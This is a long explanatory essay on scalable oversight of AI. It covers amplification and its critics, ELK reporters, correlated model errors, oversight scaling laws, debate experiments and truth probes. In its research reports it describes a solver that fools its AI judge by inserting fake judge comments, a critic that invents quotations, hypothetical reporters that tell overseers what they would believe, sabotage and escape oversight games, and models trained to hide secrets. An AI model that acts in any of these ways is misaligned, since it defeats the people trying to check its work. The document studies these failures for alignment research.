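A physicist who studies relativity for ten years also divides it into small problems. But after a few months of exercises, the physicist knows the derivative as a single idea and can use it to think about other things. When a worker stops after a day, other workers get only the notes, not that familiarity. The textbook problem is therefore largely whether notes can replace it. Christiano thought the most interesting obstacle to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any one member of a group to understand, and that the usual ways of organising people mostly don't address it.

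### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed this point in a long critique that he published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme.

Yudkowsky imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stops. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change without writing out the full table of second derivatives. Thinking of acceleration helps people understand an ordinary second derivative, but he chose this example because he thought no everyday comparison explains it well enough to build anything with. He could see the team succeeding only by carrying out, step by step, a program that amounted to an advanced AI, which they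 would understand no better than a dog understands a computer it has been trained to operate.

This would matter for safety as well as ability, because the scheme relies on the people in it to keep the whole system acting in their interests. Yudkowsky compared the scheme with the philosopher John Searle's story of an English speaker in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. If the room's replies included a dinner order, the person inside couldn't choose a dish they like, because they wouldn't know they were ordering. Similarly, good people who carry out steps they don't understand can't tell which step is harmful, even if they are free to refuse it.

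Christiano once described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps fair.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that harmful behaviour has a specific cause, a process that searches hard for the wrong kind of result. He wanted to start with weak assistants that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without creating one, and repeat. He accepted that a team of well-meaning members could unintentionally carry out a harmful search, and said amplification works only if it can increase capability without this happening.

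The two also disagreed about what such a team could achieve. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people of slightly below average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. He was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but he understood that trainers couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

He gave the example of a Go program that plays better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a fast copy of its later states and running that for longer won't improve play beyond that point, and without an outside score no one can tell that progress has stopped. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to arrive at good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

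Yudkowsky's argument is convincing in the extreme case where the workers understand nothing of what they are doing. But a worker might not understand a method and still know what it is for, how to test it and what would count as a failure, as most people do with the software they use. As a partial remedy, Ought suggested letting workers turn the whole tree of questions and answers into an object that other workers can examine. It also recognized that examining a huge computation in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons as the original problem, so a team that needs the remedy may be unable to use it.

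Christiano thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided, and he proposed to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time, so he didn't offer to test Hessian-free optimization itself. He thought amplification could do things that looked harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would accept as hard. They ended by hoping to find simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

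### Toy tasks and teams of people

The experiments of 2018 couldn't settle whether real questions can be divided into checkable parts, because a ready-made program divided the questions. The shuffling task was one of five, and the others were also easy to divide. In one, the assistant had to sum a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0xx1xx, where each x can be 0 or 1. The program replaced the first x with 0 and then with 1, asked for the two totals and added them. Four rounds of this divided the 16 matching strings into single strings, whose values the program could look up.

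Finding the shortest route between two points in a 64-point network needed more calls to the program than any other task. The program queried the assistant for the first point on the route and then for the remaining distance. To improve the assistant's suggestions, the program compared each one with another suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever the assistant estimated was closer to the destination. So a question can sometimes be divided even when nobody knows the right first step, as long as the assistant can improve a guess.

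Amplification only doubled the computation per question in these experiments. This was partly because each training answer, which took three to ten calls to the assistant, was used in about ten rounds of training. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of how to split questions.

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested splitting with people in a relay game, where 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles that needed some mathematics and a short program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and a page of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The organisers thought one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

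The comparison is rough, because the players had little practice and spent little time on each of many puzzles. The way they failed is more informative than the comparison. One chain reached 41 players and made real progress, but a single wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled that reading the problem and the earlier notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The game went best when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

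In a later trial, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step, but never the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

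The trial covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and collected 2,722 judgements:

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| True claims that the method accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| All claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The 100% rests on two accepted claims. Splitting seems to have helped a little. Rejecting every claim would have classified 51% correctly. Ought picked the cut-off scores for each column after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice of cut-offs, the version with subclaims classified 59% correctly, and only 60% of the claims it accepted were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether adding subclaims was better than giving quotations alone.

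Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well. Readers of the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, partly because one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation contained enough of it. True claims could also be hard to support with quotations. A review may show that the critic admires the film through its descriptions of several scenes, without containing a sentence of praise to quote.

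Ought expected larger trees to help, and hoped that inexperienced judges could eventually check experts' arguments in fields the judges knew nothing about. Small trials are also weak evidence against amplification, because it is supposed to imitate teams of millions or billions. One reader of a later discussion pointed out that amplification might work even if no group of people with limited time ever solves the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read. This defence is fair, but it also means that trials with volunteers can't test the most important part of the idea.

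### A book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to whole novels. They divided each book into short passages and trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one was left. If each pass shortens the text tenfold, three passes turn 100,000 words into 100. People wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts, but they only had to read the text the model was given at that step. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

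To test the result, each pair of readers read one of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its book summaries also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps, and often read like lists of events.

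Some errors came from passages that make sense only in context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand at a ball. The chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only a short passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. A better way of dividing the work could fix this. One member of the team later wrote that they should probably have tried more complicated divisions from the start. For example, if a character appears in chapter two without explanation, the model could generate a question about who this is, and a copy given chapter one could answer it.

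Asking questions works less well when nobody knows what to ask. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a slowly growing love or resentment that shows only in small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the book summary even if it is what the book is about. Detective stories pose a similar problem, because a detail in chapter three may not matter until chapter thirty.

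The detective story is the easier case because the last chapter reveals what to look for. If the gardener did it, the model can go back and check every chapter for evidence about the gardener. A hidden theme is harder because somebody has to suspect it first. A team could search the book for each of thousands of possible themes, but that would take a lot of work, and the team would still have to judge which faint pattern was real. Christiano's worry about intuitions is similar, because no single person in the tree sees enough of the cases an intuition is based on.

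### Language models as the workers

Language models can replace Ought's volunteers, which makes large divisions much cheaper to try. In an early test, EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions either in steps or all at once. The model got 66% right in steps and 15% directly with one level of nesting, 39% and 4% with two levels, and 17% and 2% with three. Splitting helped more on harder problems, increasing the number of correct answers about fourfold at one level and about elevenfold at three. But most answers to the hardest problems were still wrong, because one bad step is enough to spoil the result.

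By 2026, teams of AI agents were doing far larger jobs, and their success depended heavily on how they shared the work. That year the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the first attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Like the players in Ought's relay, they needed to know what to do next without reconstructing everything the others had done.

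They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used the tree to choose what to prove next. Plain-language descriptions of each theorem let them find and reuse one another's results. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. A person occasionally told them which part to prioritize.

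Mathematics divides so well largely because statements can be separated from proofs. An agent that needs a theorem has to know exactly what it states, but not why it is true. If every small proof is valid and uses only what the others have established, the whole proof is valid too, even if no agent has seen all of it. This did not hold for the film reviews, where an accurate subclaim could still give the wrong impression.

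Such proofs can also be very deep. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a project by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick in which one network of 30,298 mathematical statements contains a chain of dependencies 458 layers long. If each layer had a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of being right.

The largest project so far concerns finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had proved that the list of these groups was complete, in more than 500 articles written over several decades and totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI mathematics company Axiom, reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff turned this work into a computer-checked proof in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of Lean. According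 to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the proof contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and similar items, which works out to about 21 lines each.

Checking the pieces exposed mistakes that had survived for decades. Most were trivial, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A published argument for it was flawed, so the new proof had to use a different one.

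This is strong evidence that a team can establish something no member could check alone. It is weaker evidence about the relativity textbook, because the agents already knew a great deal of mathematics, whereas Christiano's workers have never learned calculus. The agents also started from a plan that people had drawn up from the published papers. Mathematicians had spent decades working out how to divide the problem, and the agents mostly had to follow and repair that division.

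### Judgements that no program can check

Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its version of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The Tsinghua and Warwick system pauses for human input on uncertain points. But the final statement is often short enough for a mathematician to read, and Lean can check the millions of lines behind it.

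Christiano's programmer, who feels that some code will be hard to maintain, has no such statement to check. A team could agree on a substitute that a computer can verify in seconds, for instance that no part of the program is longer than fifty lines and that every part has a test. But a program can meet both conditions and still be hard to maintain, so the team still wouldn't know whether the programmer is right.

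Dividing the program among reviewers doesn't fix this. An online shop's code might calculate sales tax in forty places. If each piece of code is short, correct and clear, forty reviewers could approve them all without making a mistake. The problem appears only when the tax law changes and somebody has to find all forty. Unlike the validity of Lean proofs, the clarity of code can be lost when pieces are combined.

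An assisted person could do better by asking a different kind of question, such as whether any rule appears in more than one place. Programmers have names for many common faults like this, and a tree of assistants could look for each one more patiently than any person would. They could also list the changes the shop will probably need next year and count how many files each would affect. These questions would probably improve the person's judgement, and one round of amplification needs only a modest improvement.

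Dividing a question about software design into checkable parts leaves out the faults that experienced programmers notice but can't describe. Somebody also has to weigh the answers. One design may be easier to change but slower to run, and no fact about the code determines which matters more. When Christiano and colleagues worked through a similar choice between two public transport plans for a city, they expected the person to make such value judgements at many points, and hoped that the assistant would learn them along with everything else.

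Experience does eventually test such judgements. After two years of changes, the shop's programmers will know whether the code was hard to maintain. But training a model this way would mean waiting years for each batch of results, and the researchers expected a ten-year delay for transport. The programmers would also never find out how the other design would have turned out.

Without a checker, the only protection against a bad division is another person's judgement, which the division was supposed to improve. Several reviewers can catch one another's slips, but if they all overlook the same kind of fault, more reviewers won't help, and neither will another level of assistants trained on their answers.

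## Whether each level keeps up with the model it has to check

Each round of amplification gives people a better assistant, but that assistant is also the next model they must check, so their ability to check has to keep up with the model's abilities in every round.

If Christiano's target for universality were met, an overseer with a fixed multiple of the model's compute would always know enough to check the model, but nobody has proved that people can meet it. A more modest hope is that models change gradually, so that whatever kept the last model honest might need only a small adjustment to work on the next one.

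### Adjusting the last reporter

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. ARC's *ELK prize results* attributes a version of this hope to three of the winning entries. The trainers build a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and train a reporter for each. Training favours the reporter that differs least from the previous one, rather than the simplest.

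Suppose a human simulator, which tells people what they would believe, takes 1,000 units of complexity to describe. A direct translator for the first predictor takes 200, and each new predictor adds 150. After ten upgrades the translator takes 1,700 units, so trainers who started from scratch would get the simulator. But trainers who adjust the previous reporter need only 150 more units to update the translator, compared with 1,000 to switch to the simulator, so they keep the translator. Many machine learning researchers similarly think that in ordinary training, a model that is honest early on stays honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

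Keeping up becomes difficult if a predictor starts to represent the world in a completely different way. The contest report's example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A weak predictor might track every square. A stronger one might track small patterns that travel across the grid, called "gliders", and work out what happens when they meet. There may be no useful method between these two.

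The predictor can still change over gradually, for example by averaging both forecasts and giving the glider forecast a weight of 1% at first and a little more after each update. The reporter can't do the same, because it needs a whole new translation as soon as the gliders affect the forecast at all. If that translation takes 1,200 units, adding a human simulator for the new part would take fewer. The reporter would then give honest answers about what the predictor worked out from squares but misleading ones about what it worked out from gliders. Tests that covered only what the predictor worked out from squares wouldn't reveal this.

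A predictor that uses both methods may need its own way to convert gliders into squares, for instance to simulate an important region in more detail, and a reporter could reuse it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the predictor might gain more by getting better at working with gliders until it no longer needed squares. Like ARC's other counterexamples, this one only has to be possible, so it doesn't establish how often real models change so abruptly or whether trainers could avoid the jump by taking smaller steps.

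Adding levels doesn't rule out the human simulator either. Some contestants proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an overseer a few steps further along, who can still miss some kinds of tampering. ARC's human simulator already imitates the end of such a series, in which AI helps people train AI that helps people train more AI. That simulator may be too complicated for training to favour, or it may always be right, but someone would have to show this.

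### One wrong answer among 625

Assistants also make ordinary mistakes, and these can build up even if every model is honest. Suppose a person splits a question into five, an assistant splits each of those into five, and so on for four layers. There are 5⁴ = 625 questions at the bottom. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

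0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. The obvious remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. Two or three of the answers are then wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and the chance that all 625 majorities are right rises to about 83%. (This is the right sum for an argument that needs every step. Many arguments can survive a few wrong answers, but people can also make mistakes at the 156 points where they combine the answers.)

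Voting in every round could make assistants more reliable as they become more capable. Suppose three teams each split a question into five, and the next assistant learns the majority answer. If the current assistant is wrong 1% of the time, each team is wrong about 4.9% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The next round starts from that lower rate. But if the first assistant is wrong 2% of the time, the error rate rises to 2.6% after one round and 4.2% after two. Voting reduces errors from round to round only if the first assistant's error rate is below about 1.5%, assuming that distillation adds no errors of its own.

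All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose each copy of the assistant still errs 1% of the time, but 0.1% of the time all the copies make the same mistake. The chance of getting all 625 majorities right then falls from 83% to about 46%. Asking a thousand copies instead of three raises it only to about 54%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. If the copies share half of their errors, the chance with three votes is about 4%.

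Copies of one assistant are likely to share many errors, since they learned from the same answers. Using models from different companies may not fix this, because they also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a benchmark on which a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and the vote could not pick out the model that was right.

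### How alike the mistakes are

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that are each wrong on 1% of claims would both be wrong on 1 claim in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but on about 31 in 10,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

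Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of roughly this size when they tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims. They read each model's verdict both from its written answers and from its internal activity. The internal activity gave more accurate verdicts, but the models' errors were at least as correlated. With one method of reading the activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore prioritize accuracy over a different model family.

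People can find some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking both models, for example, whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. The test misses the mistake if both models answer both questions wrongly, because those answers don't contradict each other. Models that have learned to be consistent will fail mostly in this second way, so the test becomes less useful as models improve.

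*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which suggests that it will get harder for one model to catch another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. A model and its immediate successor usually share both. In amplification, the successor has also learned from its predecessor's answers, so the predecessor is an especially poor choice for an independent check.

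Each level may still catch many of its successor's mistakes. Whether a series of such checks is reliable depends on how often each one succeeds.

### How many steps to take

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well an overseer keeps up with the model it checks. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent: finding a hidden culprit in a group, judging a debate, spotting sabotage in a computer program, and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

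Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model has a general rating, taken from a public chatbot leaderboard, and two ratings in each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. They expected that, as general ratings rise, a game rating would stay flat until models are capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when there is nothing left to learn. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

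The slopes of the lines differed a lot between games. Judges of debates got better as their general ability rose, while debaters didn't. With sabotaged programs, saboteurs gained much more from greater ability than inspectors did. This is less alarming because the stronger saboteurs were mostly better at writing sabotage that worked, and no better at hiding it when it did.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if people crossed a large gap in several steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that becomes the next overseer. If overseers and opponents improve at the same rate, and one rating point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the chance that all *n* steps succeed can be written as

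P(n) = [1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ

Here *g* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and *a* is the overseer's lead in the game against an opponent of equal general ability.

Taking smaller steps helps only if the game already favours the overseer. Suppose *g* and *a* are both 800. A single step succeeds half the time. Two steps succeed about 83% of the time, because each overseer faces an opponent much closer to its own ability. Five steps are best, at about 88%, and with ten the success rate falls to about 85% because more steps can fail. If *a* is 0, so that the overseer and an equally able opponent are evenly matched, one step succeeds about 1% of the time and two steps only 0.8%.

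Even then, the ladder has a limit. In the best case above, each of the five steps succeeds about 97.5% of the time. After 28 steps of the same size, the chance that none has failed is about one half. When the overseer's lead is very large, the best number of steps under the formula is roughly one for every 174 points of general ability, and each step is almost certain to succeed. People could climb indefinitely only if that lead kept growing.

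For a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates are:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Spotting sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge could get 50% in debate by tossing a coin, so the figure for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. As the gap grows, the best number of steps rises in every game except sabotage. In sabotage, two steps are best for a certain range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps because the saboteurs' advantage is too great.

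I would not read these percentages as forecasts.

Engels and colleagues ran only single games and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. They also told the models to play the villain, and the strongest model they used was a version of GPT-4o, far weaker than the models of 2026. The condition on *a* is the more lasting result, but it still assumes that skill at overseeing grows smoothly with general ability. A sudden change in how a model represents the world would break that assumption.

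### Judges who can see everything

Researchers have also directly measured how much an assistant helps a judge. Many early experiments, reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In these experiments, debate could beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story too. In 2024, AI judges that could see the whole problem in mathematics, coding and logic gained little from debate.

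Part of the early benefit therefore came from debaters quoting things the judge hadn't read. This is a poor model of inaccessible information, because the drone operator in the earlier example already had all the data.

Elasky and colleagues tested that situation with programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that saw the full problem and answer judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

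The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one of the failed pairings, researchers reviewed a set of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them. With a critic, it had done so in only 16–31%, and had started to summarise the critic instead. Further rounds of argument added no benefit beyond that of a single critique.

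So the benefit can persist when the judge has all the information. But the explanation is still tentative, because there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable.

### People with assistants

People seem to gain from debate in some cases where AI judges don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden documents but knew far more than the judges. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

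This is encouraging, but less so than the 16-point gain suggests. Guessing would get 50%, and the people who read debates started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked a different question on the same topic, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Combining people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more AI judges helped much less, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give way, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion helped only when the seven judges were a mixture of models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The effect of debate on individual AI judges also varied. It raised GPT-5.2's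 accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* tested a different kind of help, on the task of checking facts in sentences written by AI. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1%. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

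On the sentences that went to people, the AI was right only about 60% of the time. People did better than that without help, but the AI's evidence was still useful to them. An assistant can therefore help someone who is better at the task than it is, which is encouraging for using an older model to check a newer one. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall.

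The benefit also did not last. In a later round, people from the same pool, who by then had more practice, scored 82.7% without help. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The assistant had stayed the same while the people improved. In amplification both sides change every round, so a form of help that worked at level 3 would need testing again at level 4.

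### A judge that stands still

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, come closest to testing a gap between solver and judge that changes during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems using RLAIF, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout, as if an older generation were overseeing a new one. The solver started slightly below the judge's own score of about 67% and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

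Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. Late in training, it did so in nearly every solution, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards.

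The two points matter less than accuracy holding steady afterward. Without an answer key, trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by limiting how much it could think and write. The solver then fooled the judge sooner, and the critic began to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, a longer exchange can partly compensate for a wider gap between the judge and the players, though the players did not argue as honest advisers would.

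Without a word limit, the critic won the contest almost every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite accurately when its reward depended on that alone. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, so progress was limited by the judge rather than by what the critic knew.

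The experiment covers a single generation. Kenton and colleagues did not use the trained solver to judge a still stronger model, the step at which one generation's mistakes would begin to affect the next.

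## Whether a model trained on checkable answers is truthful about the rest

People would need far fewer levels of amplification if honesty carried over from the questions they can check to the ones they can't. They could train a model on the first kind, ask it about the second, and believe what it said. Christiano's definition of accessible information allows for this, so if transfer is reliable, much of the residue becomes accessible without further amplification.

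### The weight of Neptune

Suppose a model learns to state the weight of anything people can put on a scale, and someone then asks it how much Neptune weighs. On Christiano's definition, Neptune's weight is accessible by transfer if the model correctly answers about 10²⁶ kg. The commenter on the 2020 essay complained that people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one have no reason to believe either.

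In Christiano's formal version, the simplest rule that answers every accessible question correctly has to get Neptune right too. But at least two rules fit all the bags of flour that people can weigh. One gives the weight of the object, and the other gives the figure that people would accept as its weight. The definition makes everything depend on which is simpler, and nobody can find that out by weighing more flour. (The second rule is the one that BAD and the human simulator follow.)

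Friedl and colleagues give a more practical example. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels might learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would lead to different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is the code people most need the model to assess.

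The commenter saw one use for unverifiable transfer. If many groups train their AI systems and hope that their values transfer, the groups whose values happen to transfer correctly will have an advantage. But human values seemed less likely to transfer than most goals an AI might have, so the commenter thought people should try this only if they had no alternative.

Astronomers settled the case of Neptune directly, without having to trust a model, by calculating its mass from the orbit of its moon Triton. Where no such check exists, the best available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model as if they couldn't check certain answers, then check them. If truthfulness transfers to those answers in many such experiments, people have some reason to expect it to transfer in the next case, though the facts that nobody can check may differ from the facts that researchers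 chose to set aside.

### Weak teachers, truth probes and quirky models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran a well-known experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human trainer. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They knew the correct answers because the questions came from standard datasets with answer keys.

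Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Students typically recovered roughly that share on language tasks. An extra training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. The results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

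So a strong model can learn what a task is from a teacher who often gets it wrong. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the test was too easy. GPT-4 had probably seen similar tasks, with good human answers, in its pretraining text. And a model that has read a great deal of human writing may imitate human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's. The second reason matters more here, because a student that can predict its teacher's errors could learn to give the answers its teacher would give, including the wrong ones.

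*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to do without a teacher by looking for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The researchers gave the model two versions of each yes-or-no question, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations. They trained it without labels, only to give the two versions probabilities that added up to about 1, as those of a statement and its opposite should, and that were not both close to one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was more accurate than asking the model directly, by an average of four percentage points. The correct answers again came from answer keys, but the researchers used them only for scoring.

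But many things besides truth have this structure. For any property that a question either has or lacks, a probe can give the "yes" version probability 1 and the "no" version probability 0 when the property is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always certain, so it meets the conditions perfectly without tracking truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a version of this and showed it happening in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the probes learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was favourable. When the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes often picked up her opinion. This is uncomfortably close to the human simulator, since the probe had found what somebody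 believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported a more basic weakness, which was that probes that worked on plain statements could fail on statements containing the word "not".

Probes do better when they have some correct labels to learn from. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from EleutherAI, tested this with "quirky" models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. The researchers therefore knew both the right answer and when a model would give a wrong one. They trained probes on the model's activations for Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The model's own outputs distinguished true answers from false ones better on Alice's questions than on Bob's, and the best kind of probe recovered 89% of that gap. It recovered 75%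 when Bob's questions were also harder than any used to train the probe.

This is good evidence that a model can compute the right answer and then give a different one, and that a simple tool can still find the right one. But the quirk was a superficial change, made by briefly training a model that could already answer correctly. A model that had learned from the start to say what people believe might not represent the truth in a way that a simple tool could find.

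### Secrets that researchers planted

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code and refused to reveal them. A third learned from 500 examples that its user was, say, a woman. It gave advice suited to a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, but when asked the user's gender, it said it had no idea.

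A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had given the models the secrets. They also confirmed that the models used the secrets in tasks that required them.

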